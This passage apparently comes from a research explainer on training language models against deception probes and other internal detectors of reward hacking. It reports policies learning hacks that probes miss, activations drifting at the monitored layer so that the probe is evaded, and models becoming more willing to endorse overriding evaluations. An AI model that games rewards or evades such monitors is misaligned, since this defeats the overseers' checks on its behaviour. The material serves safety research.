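| Condition | Average drift |
|---|---|
| Deception probe, penalty | −0.24 |
| Probe trained on actual hacks, penalty, repeated runs | 0.00 |
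| Probe trained on actual hacks, penalty, new runs | −0.32 |
| Deception probe, screening | none |

The policy first learned to hack in ways that the probe had missed from the start, and its activations shifted only after hacking had become common. The drift was strongest at the layer the probe monitored, weaker at a nearby earlier layer, and absent or slightly positive at the others. Stronger penalties were weakly associated with more drift (correlation −0.24).

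A researcher who worked on a related study proposed another explanation, that training on hacks makes the model stop representing them as deceptive. Some of the drift also appeared without a probe (−0.17 on a fixed set of hacks). The researcher then fine-tuned the original model, without a detector, on responses from the models that had evaded the probe. The drift was −0.27, about the same as the −0.25 in the model that had written the responses. The model also became more likely to endorse overriding an evaluation when asked about it.

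This explanation fits the argument about gradients, since the drift would be a side effect of what the model learned to write. But it cannot explain the run without hacks, where the probe's recall almost halved, or the large drift in runs where the probe suppressed hacking. The penalty probably causes some drift itself, perhaps because the weights that make a response more likely also shape its activations.

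### The dispute over training on internals

Some AI safety researchers oppose any use of a model's internals in training. Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) describes a common belief that this is "the most forbidden technique". Opponents worry that training against an interpretability tool destroys its value as an independent check on the model, which developers need. The run in which the probe deteriorated without any visible change illustrates this danger.

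Nanda, who advised the experiments by Wong and colleagues, argues that the research should go ahead. He does not know whether using internals to train frontier models would be good on balance, but he thinks it could plausibly help safety a great deal and that it would be a mistake not to find out. He also expects little risk in the near future, because frontier developers would have to rebuild highly optimised training software. A commenter on his post asked why developers could not fairly easily use internals in post-training.

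Part of the dispute concerns Goodfire, an interpretability company that critics have attacked for investing in this area. Goodfire's *Intentional design* describes the company's aim of using interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each training example. Goodfire argues that developers currently steer training only occasionally and with poor control.

Supporters also argue that a detector might prevent sophisticated deception from developing, even if a sophisticated deceiver could fool it. If a model has to pass through a stage of clumsy deception first, a detector that catches clumsy deception could keep training from producing anything worse. The coding experiments give this argument limited support. The probe trained on actual hacks stopped hacking from taking hold, but the deception probe missed many of the earliest and simplest hacks, so it would not have intervened reliably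 at any stage.

A compromise would be to train against one detector and keep another for testing. The results for judges are discouraging, because judges not used in training also failed. Probes may be easier to separate, since Wong and colleagues found little harmful drift at layers far from the monitored one. But the researcher who proposed the alternative explanation also found a large shift at one of those layers.

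### Features as rewards and gradient regularisation

Developers can also reward signs of good behaviour inside the model, rather than penalise signs of hacking. *Features as Rewards* (2026), by Prasad and colleagues, proposes this for open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer. For example, a probe for factual accuracy could supply the reward for a biography. Wong and colleagues note that many studies that use probes this way run them on a frozen copy of the model. The copy processes the policy's text with fixed weights, so the probe's score for a given text cannot drift. The policy can still learn to write text that the probe scores too highly, and this risk may be greater than with a penalty because the probe supplies the reward itself.

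Gradient regularisation needs no detector. In its general form, it maximises the reward minus a penalty on the size of the reward's gradient:

```
J(θ) − λ × ‖∇θ J(θ)‖²
```

Gradient regularisation favours policies whose reward changes little when the weights change slightly. *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is based on the idea that rewards are more accurate in such regions. The method has no detector for the policy to evade and needs no flagging threshold, but it also gives no warning that a loophole exists. Wang, Pham and colleagues argue that methods of this type mainly address superficial biases, such as a preference for long answers. A very reliable loophole could be a particular problem, because if a policy hacks successfully every time, J is at its maximum and its gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero too. Regularisation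 would have to keep the policy from reaching that point, because it would not move the policy away afterwards.
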